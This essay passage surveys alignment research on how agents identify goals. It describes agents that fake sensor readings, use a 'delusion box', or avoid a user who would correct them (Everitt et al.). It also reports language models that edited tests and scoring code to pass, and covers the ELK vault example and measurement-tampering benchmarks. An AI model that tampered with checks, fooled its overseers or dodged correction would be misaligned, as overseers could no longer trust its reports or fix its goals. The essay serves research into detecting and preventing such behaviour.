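All these methods assume that the agent is right about what is causing its sense data. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a distant civilization with enormous computing power could change the agent's mind about this in order to influence what it does. The civilization could simulate a million agents just like ours and give them the same sense data, including the same labelled pictures. Our agent cannot tell whether it is the original or one of the copies. If it decides that it is probably a copy, the most probable cause of its diamond pictures is whatever the simulators used to produce them, rather than a stone.

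Arbital's page on ontology identification calls this Christiano's hack, after Paul Christiano, who asked not to have his name on it because he thought other people had seen the problem before he wrote about it. Rolf Nelson had suggested in 2007 that a friendly AI might use simulations in this way to influence an unfriendly one.

The harm comes from our agent's beliefs about the simulators, so they never have to make contact. Arbital gives three conditions for this harm. First, the agent must reason about its sense data as the product of a physical world that could contain copies of it. Second, it must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use a decision theory that links their choice to run the copies to the agent's prediction of that choice. Third, its goal must depend on its beliefs about its environment, as it does if we define diamond as the cause of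 certain pictures.

Let $N$ be the number of copies and $w$ the prior weight of each copy compared with the original. Then

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{Nw}{1+Nw}$$

With a million copies, the result depends heavily on $w$:

| Weight of each copy, if the original has weight 1 | Weight of all the copies | Probability of being a copy |
|---|---|---|
| one thousandth | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| one millionth | 1 | 50% |
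| one billionth | 0.001 | 0.1% |

How much influence this gives the simulators depends on how the utility function uses the probability that the agent is a copy. Suppose they generate the "diamond" pictures from a database of paperclips, so that "diamond" refers to paperclips if the agent is a copy. A program that finds only the most probable cause switches the whole goal to paperclips once that probability passes 50 per cent. An agent that identifies the cause separately under each hypothesis also considers how much it can achieve under each. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is a copy, it makes paperclips only if a copy could make more than one tonne of them for every 1,000 tonnes of diamond the original could make. A copy in a simulation that runs for a few minutes on a small computer may not be able to make that many.

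### How much weight the copies deserve

AIXI gives weight to programs that predict its sense data, and a program that does this by simulating a universe also has to specify whose sense data to read. Picking one copy out of a million takes about 20 bits, which divides the program's weight by about a million, so the million copies together weigh no more than a single copy that needs no index. The weight AIXI gives to being a copy therefore depends on how many bits it takes to describe the simulators' universe and find the copies in it. An agent that instead gave equal weight to every observer, real or simulated, would be almost certain that it is a copy whenever it believed that a million copies exist.

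A commenter on the Arbital page, apparently Christiano, made the related point that AIXI's hypotheses include some quite simple predictors that reject the simulation argument. If the best of these is 30 bits longer than the best predictor that accepts the argument, it still has about a billionth of that predictor's weight. AIXI may well think it is in a simulation, but it can't be as certain as an agent that counts all observers equally. The commenter regarded counting them equally as a serious failure of learning.

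Christiano also raised a broader worry about the universal prior, AIXI's weighting of programs. Some short programs might make their predictions through a simulated civilization, as in Arbital's example of AIXI's webcam. The inhabitants might work out which streams of data matter to important decision-makers elsewhere, reproduce those streams accurately, and then make a false prediction when it would benefit them. A program that describes our own physics needs many bits to specify a particular camera on Earth. A program containing the civilization might need fewer, because the inhabitants look for important cameras themselves.

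Cohen disputed this in the comments collected as *What is process-based RL?*, arguing that the inhabitants have to guess which program they live in and which part of their universe it reads out as its prediction. However intelligent they are, their uncertainty limits the average logarithm of the probability that they act on the right answer. If there are $2^{40}$ equally likely possibilities, they lose at least 40 bits. He also pointed out that a program without any inhabitants could directly favour data that matter to decision-makers, though it would need extra bits to specify that preference.

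The outcome depends on these lengths. Suppose specifying our camera in the ordinary way takes 60 bits, the inhabitants lose 40 bits by guessing, and the direct preference takes 30 bits to write, with everything else equal. The direct program then has $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times the weight of the inhabitants' program, and the predictions are mostly honest. If the direct preference takes 50 bits, the inhabitants' program outweighs the direct one by the same factor. Cohen gave estimates of the real lengths during the debate, but the ranges were wide and nobody knows how to measure them.

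### Protecting the agent from imagined simulators

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends building the first advanced AI systems so that they never think about aliens, since no known task requires it. This may be hard, because a capable agent that wonders why we see no other civilizations will consider distant superintelligences. The commenter who criticized equal counting thought it futile to keep sophisticated systems from considering something humans can easily imagine, and expected more ordinary methods to prevent the harm.

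One such method is for programmers to correct the mistakes an agent occasionally makes because it believes it is in a simulation. This can limit the damage as long as a few mistakes would not be disastrous. That condition is still demanding, because the errors could happen in many prediction systems at once and last until someone intervenes. An agent that is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of errors. The commenter hoped that the agent would learn it is not in a simulation after about a hundred failed predictions.

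A reply on the same page, apparently from Yudkowsky, asked whether the belief would be an error at all. A superintelligence would need very few resources to simulate an AI as it was before any great increase in its intelligence, so if bluffing did not work, the simulators would actually run the copies. A method that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. Looking for failed predictions would not help much either if the simulators copied our world faithfully until the decision that interested them.

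Arbital suggests that important changes in an agent's behaviour should also require a direct signal, such as a switch that the programmers press. Simulators can influence the agent's beliefs about distant causes, but they cannot press a switch in our laboratory.

Another possible safeguard is to give every action the same utility under any hypothesis in which the labelled pictures came from a simulation. Those hypotheses would then not affect the agent's choices, just as hypotheses about universes of quarks did not affect AIXI-atomic's. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure it is a copy would still choose its actions for their effect on real stones. But if the rule for recognizing simulations wrongly included a new theory of physics, the agent would stop caring about diamonds in the world that theory describes.

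## Manipulated sensors and convincing fakes

An agent can produce false evidence about a diamond in the same room, with no need for distant simulators. Suppose programmers want an agent to put a diamond on a pedestal, which they watch through a camera. A suitable diamond costs $10,000. For $20, the agent could play a film of a diamond on a small screen in front of the lens. For $100, it could put a replica on the pedestal, cut from lead glass dense enough to weigh the same as diamond. The table shows which plans would satisfy each of three goals.

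| Goal | Film loop | Glass replica |
|---|---|---|
| The camera shows a diamond | yes | yes |
| The pedestal holds whatever caused the pictures labelled "diamond" | no | only if the agent takes the cause to be any clear, sparkling stone |
| The object on the pedestal passes all the tests | no | yes if the tests are a camera and a scale, no if the object must also scratch ruby |

An agent with the first goal plays the film because that is the easiest plan that works. An agent with the second goal rejects the film, even though the picture would be perfect, because it scores plans by what is on the pedestal and predicts that the pedestal behind the screen would be empty. If it considers the replica, it predicts a clear, sparkling stone that does cause the picture. As with moissanite, whether that counts as success depends on how broad the agent's concept of diamond is. An agent whose concept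 is too broad would make the replica even if all its beliefs about the room were correct.

The third goal rules out the film only if the goal is about the object itself. If it instead requires the instruments to show a pass, it is again a goal about sense data, now from a scale as well as a camera, and the agent can achieve it by faking both readings.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the film loop in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are variants of AIXI, and each has access to a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that can replace any observation with another. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would do so.

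A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

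$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, the threshold is two thirds. Exploration can make the agent far more certain than that.

A goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations match a certain pattern, and each step of delay halves its value. Suppose fetching a real diamond takes ten steps and the box can display the pattern in two. The agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{2-10}$, or about 0.4 per cent. Its designers defined its goal entirely in terms of observations, though they may think of the goal as a diamond on a pedestal.

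A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to show something predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the outside world from pictures it programmed itself, so Ring and Orseau argued that the ideal version of this agent would not use the box consistently. Seeking knowledge therefore gives an agent some protection against self-delusion, but such an agent has little use for a second diamond once it understands the first.

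An agent that feeds itself false rewards can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In a special case, the world can only replace it with a program that always sets the box to give no reward. An ideal reinforcement-learning agent gets the maximum reward from the box as long as its own program survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They supported most of their results with arguments, not full proofs.

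### Scoring the model instead of the picture

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He noticed that his own motives did not depend on what he could see. His dogs, for example, were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Watching a film on television that evening would change his picture of a make-believe world, but not his beliefs about the dogs.

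Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. Let $h$ be the history of all its actions and observations, and $\rho(q)$ the prior probability of a model $q$. The agent first finds the most probable model:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

It then considers each sequence of hidden states $z$ that the model allows, and weights the utility of each by its probability:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

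If a diamond on the pedestal is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, $u(h)$ is the probability that a diamond is there, given the history $h$. This probability might be 0.99 when the agent has bought a stone from a good dealer and can see it. The film produces the same picture, but the history also contains the action of putting up the screen, so the probability is close to 0.

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three switches that change in a nearly fixed pattern. The agent can see two of them and earns utility by matching the position of the third. It can replace its observations with whatever it likes. An agent that keeps observing always knows the third switch's position, because that switch copies the position one of the visible switches had a moment earlier. An agent that replaces its observations has to extrapolate, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the pattern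 breaks. After 70 steps without a true observation, it would be right only about 72 per cent of the time. Hibbard proved that the agent does not replace its observations.

He attributed the result to the agent's need for accurate estimates, and noted that an agent in a fully predictable world would eventually stop needing to look. A diamond maximizer that has finished its work may not need to look either, but it still gains nothing from playing the film, because it knows the film does not make a diamond more likely to be there.

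This holds only if the agent scores a plan by what it now predicts would happen. If it instead scored each future by what it would believe at that time, it could put up the screen and erase its record of doing so, and the remaining history would make a diamond look probable. Keeping the whole history also lets the agent correct its past scores. If it learns on Friday that Monday's stone was glass, it can stop counting that stone as a diamond for Monday. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that utility has to depend on the entire history because the model does.

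Hibbard supported the method with examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The method also requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replied that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reply is fair for film loops but not for replicas, since an agent can have an excellent model of a piece of glass and a utility function that counts it as diamond.

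### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to keep stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains through an electrode. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides the problem into an easy and a hard one. The easy problem arises when an agent predicts what its reward system will output and tries to raise that output. The solution is for the agent to evaluate predicted futures with its present utility function. It then gains nothing by changing what the function will output later, just as someone who wants to stay sober gains nothing from a pill that would make them enjoy being drunk.

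The hard problem remains if the utility function refers to someone's judgement. Suppose the agent maximizes how pleased its owner is with the stone on the pedestal. It evaluates plans with its current utility function, so it has no reason to tamper with that function, but it can still replace the stone with a good fake, flatter the owner or drug them.

Demski describes a similar progression for goals a system learns from examples, with bridges in place of diamonds. A classifier of camera images would accept a film of a bridge. The trainers could add films as negative examples, but they cannot anticipate every trick the system might discover. Instead, the system could learn a model of the world and classify situations in that model. It might then reject a new trick for the right reason, which is that nobody built a bridge. If its model of physics changes, the system can relearn the classifier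 from the same examples, which is a simple way of rebinding the goal.

The difficulty with the strawberry and the button remains. No negative example can refute the rule "any situation that people recorded and labelled as a bridge for this system", because the trainers cannot label the same situation both positive and negative. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, the source of the magic box argument, draws the same conclusion about rewards.

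A reader of Demski's post asked whether this was just overfitting, as when a system that learned the piano in a green room concludes that playing the piano requires a green room. Training in more varied rooms would correct that mistake, but the rule about recorded and labelled examples fits any set of examples the trainers could collect. Demski suggests asking people to classify imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything, which is a bridge but not something people labelled. But to ask such questions, the system has to describe situations from its own model in terms that people understand.

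### Where the incentive arises

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to locate these incentives. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, and solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to control something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. The diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

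For an agent that a program rewards for diamonds seen by a camera, three paths matter:

| Path | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| action → stones in the room → picture → reward | bring diamonds |
| action → reward program → reward | make the program reward something easier |
| action → camera → picture → reward | tape pictures of diamonds to the lens |

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the second path with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward program wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the program. The agent can also change the program by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

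An agent that evaluates the future with its current program gains no reward by making a later program more generous, but it may still avoid a user who wants to correct it. Suppose the agent gathers rocks and the user wants to make it gather diamonds. If the agent foresees the correction, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, because its later self would otherwise gather diamonds. If it plans as if it would always follow its current program, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The programmers therefore have to choose between an agent that protects its goal from accidents and one that lets them correct it.

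The third path is the film loop. Everitt and colleagues considered a reward that depends on the agent's whole history. In principle, such a reward could be given only for the exact sequence of moves that brings the diamond, but anyone who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it. A more practical version, following Hibbard, rewards the agent for what it believes about the room and uses the camera only to inform those beliefs.

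The reward program has to read the beliefs correctly, which is difficult if the world model changes. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence that the diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model lists the same two possibilities in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). A program that reads the first number will now reward the agent for losing the diamond. An agent that foresees this rebinding problem may try to keep its old model rather than improve its physics, unless someone updates the reward program to match the new model.

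None of these changes excludes the glass replica, because it lies on the path that the designers want to keep. The agent puts something on the pedestal, forms a true belief about it and receives a reward if the program counts that belief as success. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward. Learning only to predict observations also doesn't require a model to distinguish diamond from a fake that no future observation could reveal. Anyone could detect the glass, though, by trying to scratch ruby with it.

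### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes an agent that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search program looks for actions that lead to a good video. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

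To predict what a hacked camera will show, the model must somehow represent the hacking. ARC therefore proposed using people's answers to the easy cases to train a reporter to extract that information. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers: a direct translator, which outputs what is true according to the prediction model, and a human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

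| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect film | no | yes | yes |

The first three cases can be in the training data, and both reporters answer them correctly. The fourth case is the one that matters. If people included it by mistake, their wrong label for it would favour the human simulator, much as the wrong labels favoured the button over the strawberry.

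The direct translator may also have more work to do than the simulator. In ARC's example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the prediction model records what is at each point in space. The translator has to find the diamond among those points and convert its position into one of the person's categories. It is searching for a role's realizer, and the person's ordinary picture of the world describes the role. The simulator can avoid this search if it has a good model of how people interpret videos.

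The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for proposals, and one strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses two worlds with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is happening in the world. This would count against a pure simulator, but a reporter could tell the two worlds apart and still answer wrongly about both.

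### How far more sensors help

ARC considered adding more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Suppose that guarding the diamond properly costs the agent $10,000 and fooling each sensor costs $500. With 20 sensors, fooling them all costs as much as guarding the diamond, so the agent saves nothing by deception. But if every sensor sends its readings to one recorder that the agent can falsify for $3,000, deception is cheaper again.

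| Number of sensors | Fooling each one | Falsifying the recorder | Cheapest deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $3,000 | $500 |
| 6 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

After the sixth sensor, adding more does not make deception harder. Separate recorders would help until the agent found something else the sensors had in common. The sensors also share a vulnerability to replicas, because one piece of lead glass can produce the expected readings on several cameras and a scale without any tampering.

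Deception can also become cheaper. If a more capable agent can fool each sensor for $50, it takes 200 sensors, even with separate recorders, to make deception as expensive as honest work. An agent that guards many vaults can also develop a method once and reuse it. Extra sensors are still worth having because they catch clumsy attempts and may make honesty cheaper than deception for an agent of limited ability. ARC objected that extra sensors may fail against more sophisticated plans, and that people should not have to keep adding them to protect the diamond from their own AI system.

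Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an experiment that nobody had yet run. It resembles Yudkowsky's toy environment for the strawberry but tests whether an agent can learn not to exploit a sensor. The agent gets a reward for putting an apricot on a plate, and the researchers expand what it can do in stages, each offering an easier way to get the reward without an apricot. In the early stages, a second signal marks those rewards as fake. The researchers later switch that signal off and see whether the agent uses its new abilities to supply apricots. To make the test realistic, they must also let the agent interfere with the second signal at some point, since any real sensor is within some agent's reach.

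Yudkowsky thought this was worth trying but doubted that it would solve the deeper problem, because the agent might learn only to avoid its own interference. If a stranger began pressing the reward button, Yudkowsky would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal.

### Experiments on measurement tampering

In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, turned the vault into an experiment. They wrote short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, three measurements check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The robber might replace the diamond with a replica, such as a rock of equal hardness. Someone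 might also rewrite the function that reports shine so that it always returns the value expected for a diamond, much as a film loop would deceive a camera.

The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40 per cent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive and the diamond was there, while in another 10 per cent they were all positive but the diamond was gone. A detector that treated the measurements as correct would therefore be wrong about one in five of the untrusted programs with three positive measurements.

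The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for a way to tell real successes from fakes without correct answers for the untrusted cases. They also built three other datasets. The table's last column shows how well the methods detected fakes. The other scores show how well the models predicted individual measurements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Example of a fake success | Predicting measurements | Detecting fakes |
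|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | a hard rock replaces the diamond and altered functions report the rest | 0.97 | four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | the AI forges a bank's website | 0.92 | the best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Revised texts | another instruction adds the features that the checks look for | 0.84 | the best method beat the baselines but not by enough |
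| Correctness of functions | a function that doubles its first input passes two tests of addition | 0.77 | no method beat the simple baselines |

The simple baselines were a detector trained on the trusted cases alone and the model's confidence that all the measurements would be positive. The most successful method on the stories and revised texts used cases where the measurements disagreed. If the object in the vault measures as hard as a diamond but doesn't shine, an attempt at tampering has probably failed. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to separate such cases from trusted ones, hoping that it would also recognize attempts that fully succeeded. Another method looked for signs that an untrusted success was unusual compared with trusted ones. A third erased the information in the activations that predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, then trained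 a probe on what was left.

Disagreement is useful evidence only if some attempts fail. The revised texts and the functions contained no failed attempts that left strong evidence, which may explain the weaker results there. For the diamonds, one passage in the paper says that none of the four methods came close to a probe trained on the correct answers, but a summary says that all four did. The models were small by later standards, and the researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, whereas the agent in the vault would search for tampering that the detector would miss.

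*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2023 follow-up to ARC's report, looks for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is false. A probe for such patterns could help detect a film loop if the model represents that the pedestal is empty. With a replica, people also have to ask the right question, because the true answer to "Is there a clear, sparkling stone on the pedestal?" is yes.

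By 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators had documented language models tampering with programming tasks without researchers writing the tampering for them. The models edited the tests, changed the code that timed or scored their work, or wrote programs that returned the expected answers without doing the calculation. Editing the scoring code manipulates the sensor, while a program that only returns the expected answers is a replica. Protecting the test files prevents that manipulation but not replicas. Catching a replica requires tests that the model cannot predict or someone who reads the program. These cases show that models can find both strategies, but not whether a model had the score as its goal or had learned habits that training happened to reward.

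## Defining people and their values by functional role

Programmers can add sensors to help check that a diamond is on the pedestal, but no instrument can check whether an agent has acted fairly. Programmers who want an agent to act fairly must define fairness, or at least define the people whose idea of fairness it should follow. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed defining both fairness and people by their functional roles.

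### The role of rightness

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit hold that words such as "right", "fair" and "good" get their meanings from a theory that most people use without ever having written it down. They call the theory folk morality, and their own view moral functionalism. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, sort the claims of folk morality into three groups:

- Input clauses lead from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones. Killing, for example, is typically wrong.
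- Internal role clauses connect moral terms with each other. Most people would accept that the best option is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

They then apply Lewis's method to folk morality, written as $T(M_1,\dots,M_n)$, where the $M$s are the moral terms. If "right" stood in place $i$, the definition is

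$$y\text{ is right}\iff\exists x_1\dots\exists x_n\,[\,y\text{ has }x_i\,\wedge\,T(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,]$$

Jackson and Pettit define a right act as one that has the property that fills the role of rightness in folk morality. They describe that role without moral words, so two acts that are alike in every nonmoral respect must also be alike morally. Nearly all philosophers already believed this, and Jackson and Pettit consider it an advantage of their definition that it explains why this is so.

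Jackson and Pettit also appeal to how philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much happiness they produce, object that it would sometimes permit punishing an innocent person, that it wrongly requires people to do the best act however much they must sacrifice, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern input, internal and output clauses respectively. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer them all, nothing would remain to argue about. One could reply that the clauses are evidence about which acts are right and do not fix the meaning of "right". They answer that anyone who says this has to explain what does fix it.

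Moral words may not get their meaning the way Putnam thought "water" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes a planet that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "right" as we do, to praise acts and to decide what to do, but they apply it in response to different properties than we do. If "right" named whatever property prompts people to use it, the inhabitants would mean something else by the word and could not disagree with us about what is right. Horgan and Timmons thought the inhabitants plainly would disagree with us. Moral functionalism has some trouble here too, because the input clauses differ between the two planets. Jackson and Pettit accept that some moral disputes, even on Earth, may be merely verbal.

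### Swapping "required" and "forbidden"

Suppose a moral theory consists of three internal clauses:

- No act is both required and forbidden.
- An act is required exactly when failing to do it is forbidden.
- An act is optional exactly when it is neither required nor forbidden.

If "required" and "forbidden" are swapped, all three clauses remain true. Once variables replace the moral words, nothing in the theory distinguishes required acts from forbidden ones. The definition above accepts any list of properties that fits, so every forbidden act would count as required. The earlier version, summarized in *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit* (van Roojen, 1995), works only if exactly one list fits, so "required" would name nothing.

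Michael Smith called this the permutation problem in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) and explained it with colour words. People say that red things look red to normal observers in normal light, and that red is more like orange than like green. Once variables replace all the colour words, only a pattern of similarities remains, and other assignments of colours may fit it equally well. If the colours formed a perfectly even circle, rotating it would leave the pattern unchanged. Smith thought moral words might be just as interlinked. The problem is a limited form of Newman's objection because it affects only one family of words. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, notes that Smith otherwise accepted Jackson's way of analysing moral concepts.

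Jackson's account can rule out one of the two assignments with its input and output clauses. If the theory also includes an input clause that torturing people for fun is forbidden, only one assignment fits. An output clause that people tend to do what they believe is required would also leave only one.

This works only if those clauses contain enough words from outside the network. "Murder is forbidden" does not help if "murder" just means forbidden killing. Van Roojen asked whether words such as "rational", "reasonable" and "motive" count as evaluative. If they do, variables replace them too, and it becomes easier to find several assignments that fit. If they don't, it is unclear whether the definition has reduced moral terms to nonmoral ones.

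Opposites are also easy to separate, because one good example is enough. A few examples will not separate two properties that match on torture and promises and differ only on, say, how much people owe to strangers. Philosophers could add clauses until only one property remains, but people disagree about those clauses. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, points out that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it, several sets of properties may satisfy it.

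### Whose platitudes?

Jackson deals with disagreement by defining moral words in terms of mature folk morality, the theory people would reach after enough debate and reflection. This theory would drop attitudes people come to reject and settle conflicts, such as those between their reactions to different versions of the same dilemma.

Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, argues that the end point of moral debate is harder to specify than it looks. The debate may last as long as the human race, so the definition has to refer to where it would end. It might also end badly, for instance if everyone gave in to pressure, so the definition has to refer to where it should end. Moral functionalists then need rules that separate good debate from bad, and they have to show that ordinary speakers are already committed to those rules. Otherwise there is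 no special reason to think that the theory at the end of the debate expresses what people mean now.

Jackson and Pettit allow that there may be no single end point, only several consistent theories that agree about a great deal. An agent would then have to choose between realizers. It could act where all the theories agree and ask about the rest, but the theories may disagree about urgent decisions, such as whom to treat first in an emergency.

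Knowing what fills the role of rightness would not make an agent do what is right. In the paper that van Roojen reviewed, Jackson and Pettit distinguish two ways to believe that an act is right. A person can believe it intellectually, by working through the definition, without being moved by it, or can have the dispositions that the definition describes, including a tendency to choose right acts over less right ones. As with diamond, programmers who gave an agent only the definition would still have to connect it to the utility function.

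### Reading values from a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a proposal for locating values in individual brains, written as a program for a computer with unlimited computing power. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku summed it up as "AIXI for Friendliness". The program takes a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and returns a goal for an AI.

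A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, describes how each variable depends on others, and so what would happen if someone changed one of them. For a brain, the variables might be the states of its neurons. Let $\beta$ be the function that maps a brain's state to its next state.

The program then looks for a decision algorithm, a description of the person in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. Let $\delta$ take each state of the decision algorithm to the next, and let $f$ be an interpretation that assigns a decision state to each brain state. The interpretation has to satisfy

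$$f(\beta(s))=\delta(f(s))$$

for every brain state $s$. Suppose $f$ interprets a certain pattern of firing as "wants tea and believes the kettle is empty", and the algorithm says that anyone in that state decides to fill the kettle. The next pattern in the brain must then be one that $f$ interprets as deciding to fill the kettle. Ku calls a match of this kind an isomorphism.

Many algorithms will pass, so Ku ranks them. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* says that the best algorithm greatly compresses the description of how the brain works and explains as much of it as possible. It also has coherent probabilities and makes choices that suit its goals. Philosophers call the preference for these last two traits "charity", because it credits people with as much good sense as the evidence allows.

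Once the program has found which brain states work like beliefs and desires, it must determine what they are about. Ku starts with sense data, each of which refers to its own occurrence, so a sensation of glitter means only "this sensation is happening". Every other concept is a logical or causal construction from these. A person's concept of diamond might be "the common cause of this glitter, this hardness and this coldness". The program attributes such a concept only if doing so explains the person's reasoning better than attributing thoughts about sensations alone. For instance, someone who expects the stone to stay hard in the dark seems to be thinking about the cause of the sensations.

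People also have standards for what to value and how to decide, which Ku calls higher-order. The program simulates every way the person might continue and combines the resulting utility functions. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, that follow the person's own higher-order standards, and that do not change the person's values for unrelated reasons. For example, a gambler might believe on reflection that he should care less about winning. The scores below are invented, and the last column is their product.

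| Continuation | Follows his own standards | Still the same person | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He reflects and loses interest in gambling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| He returns to the casino and comes to care about nothing else | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.048 |

The first continuation gets three times the weight of the second, although it is a quarter as likely. Finally, the program restates each person's values in terms of the things in the world that their concepts refer to, and searches for a compromise between everyone's values.

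### What Ku's program takes for granted

Ku believed that a program could compute every step except finding the shortest possible description of a brain's behaviour, which it could approximate. The running time would be far too long to be practical. Ku had written automated tests for about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones.

The other large assumption is that the program receives its ontology from outside, either from an oracle or from a world model that the AI has already learned. Someone must also have marked which parts of the model are brains. MetaEthical.AI therefore shows what an agent could do once it has found people, but it does not solve the rebinding problem for them.

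The choice of ontology can even change the compromise between people. Suppose three out of five people prefer a forest to a dam, the other two prefer the dam, and an outcome gets a point each time someone ranks it above another. The forest wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose a finer ontology distinguishes two designs of dam, and all five people slightly prefer design A. The forest gets 6 points, design A gets 7 and design B gets 2, so the agent builds a dam, even though everyone's preference between a forest and a dam is unchanged. Ku's rule differs from this one, but a reader pointed out that it also depends on how far apart outcomes are in people's rankings, which in turn depends on which outcomes the ontology treats as the same. Ku replied that this version took the ontology as given. When the same reader asked how the rule would compare a middling outcome with a gamble between the best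 and the worst, Ku agreed that people's rankings would also have to cover gambles.

### The thermostat and the ghost

A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms and opens or closes a switch. A reader of Ku's work argued that you can't tell what the thermostat is trying to do without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Likewise, people with much the same brains might seem to want different things when only their surroundings differ. An alien who examined someone with an electrode in the pleasure centre might conclude that people want pleasant brain states, while an alien who met our ancestors might conclude that they wanted nutritious food.

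Ku answered that a thermostat refers only to its own sensory state, and that a system becomes able to refer to outside things by reasoning about causes, as people do. This is a fair answer for people. Someone who turned a dial to warm the room and felt it get colder would conclude that the dial controls the air conditioner, and would turn it the other way. A thermostat in the same situation would keep cooling the room. But the answer makes reference depend entirely on the description in a person's head, which can fit the wrong thing or nothing at all.

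A woman might believe that her grandmother's ghost makes the stairs creak at night, and want the ghost to be at peace. If her concept is "whatever makes the stairs creak", it refers to the change in temperature as the house cools. An agent that served her values under this interpretation would keep the house at a constant temperature. Another reader of Ku's proposal raised the general worry that people's models may not match the real world, and that the closest match may not be what they want to refer to. Lewis's threshold for near-realizations might rule out the temperature change, but then the woman's wish has no object, and it is unclear what the agent should do for her. She might say that she wants to honour her grandmother's memory, but only if somebody told her that there is no ghost and asked what she wants.

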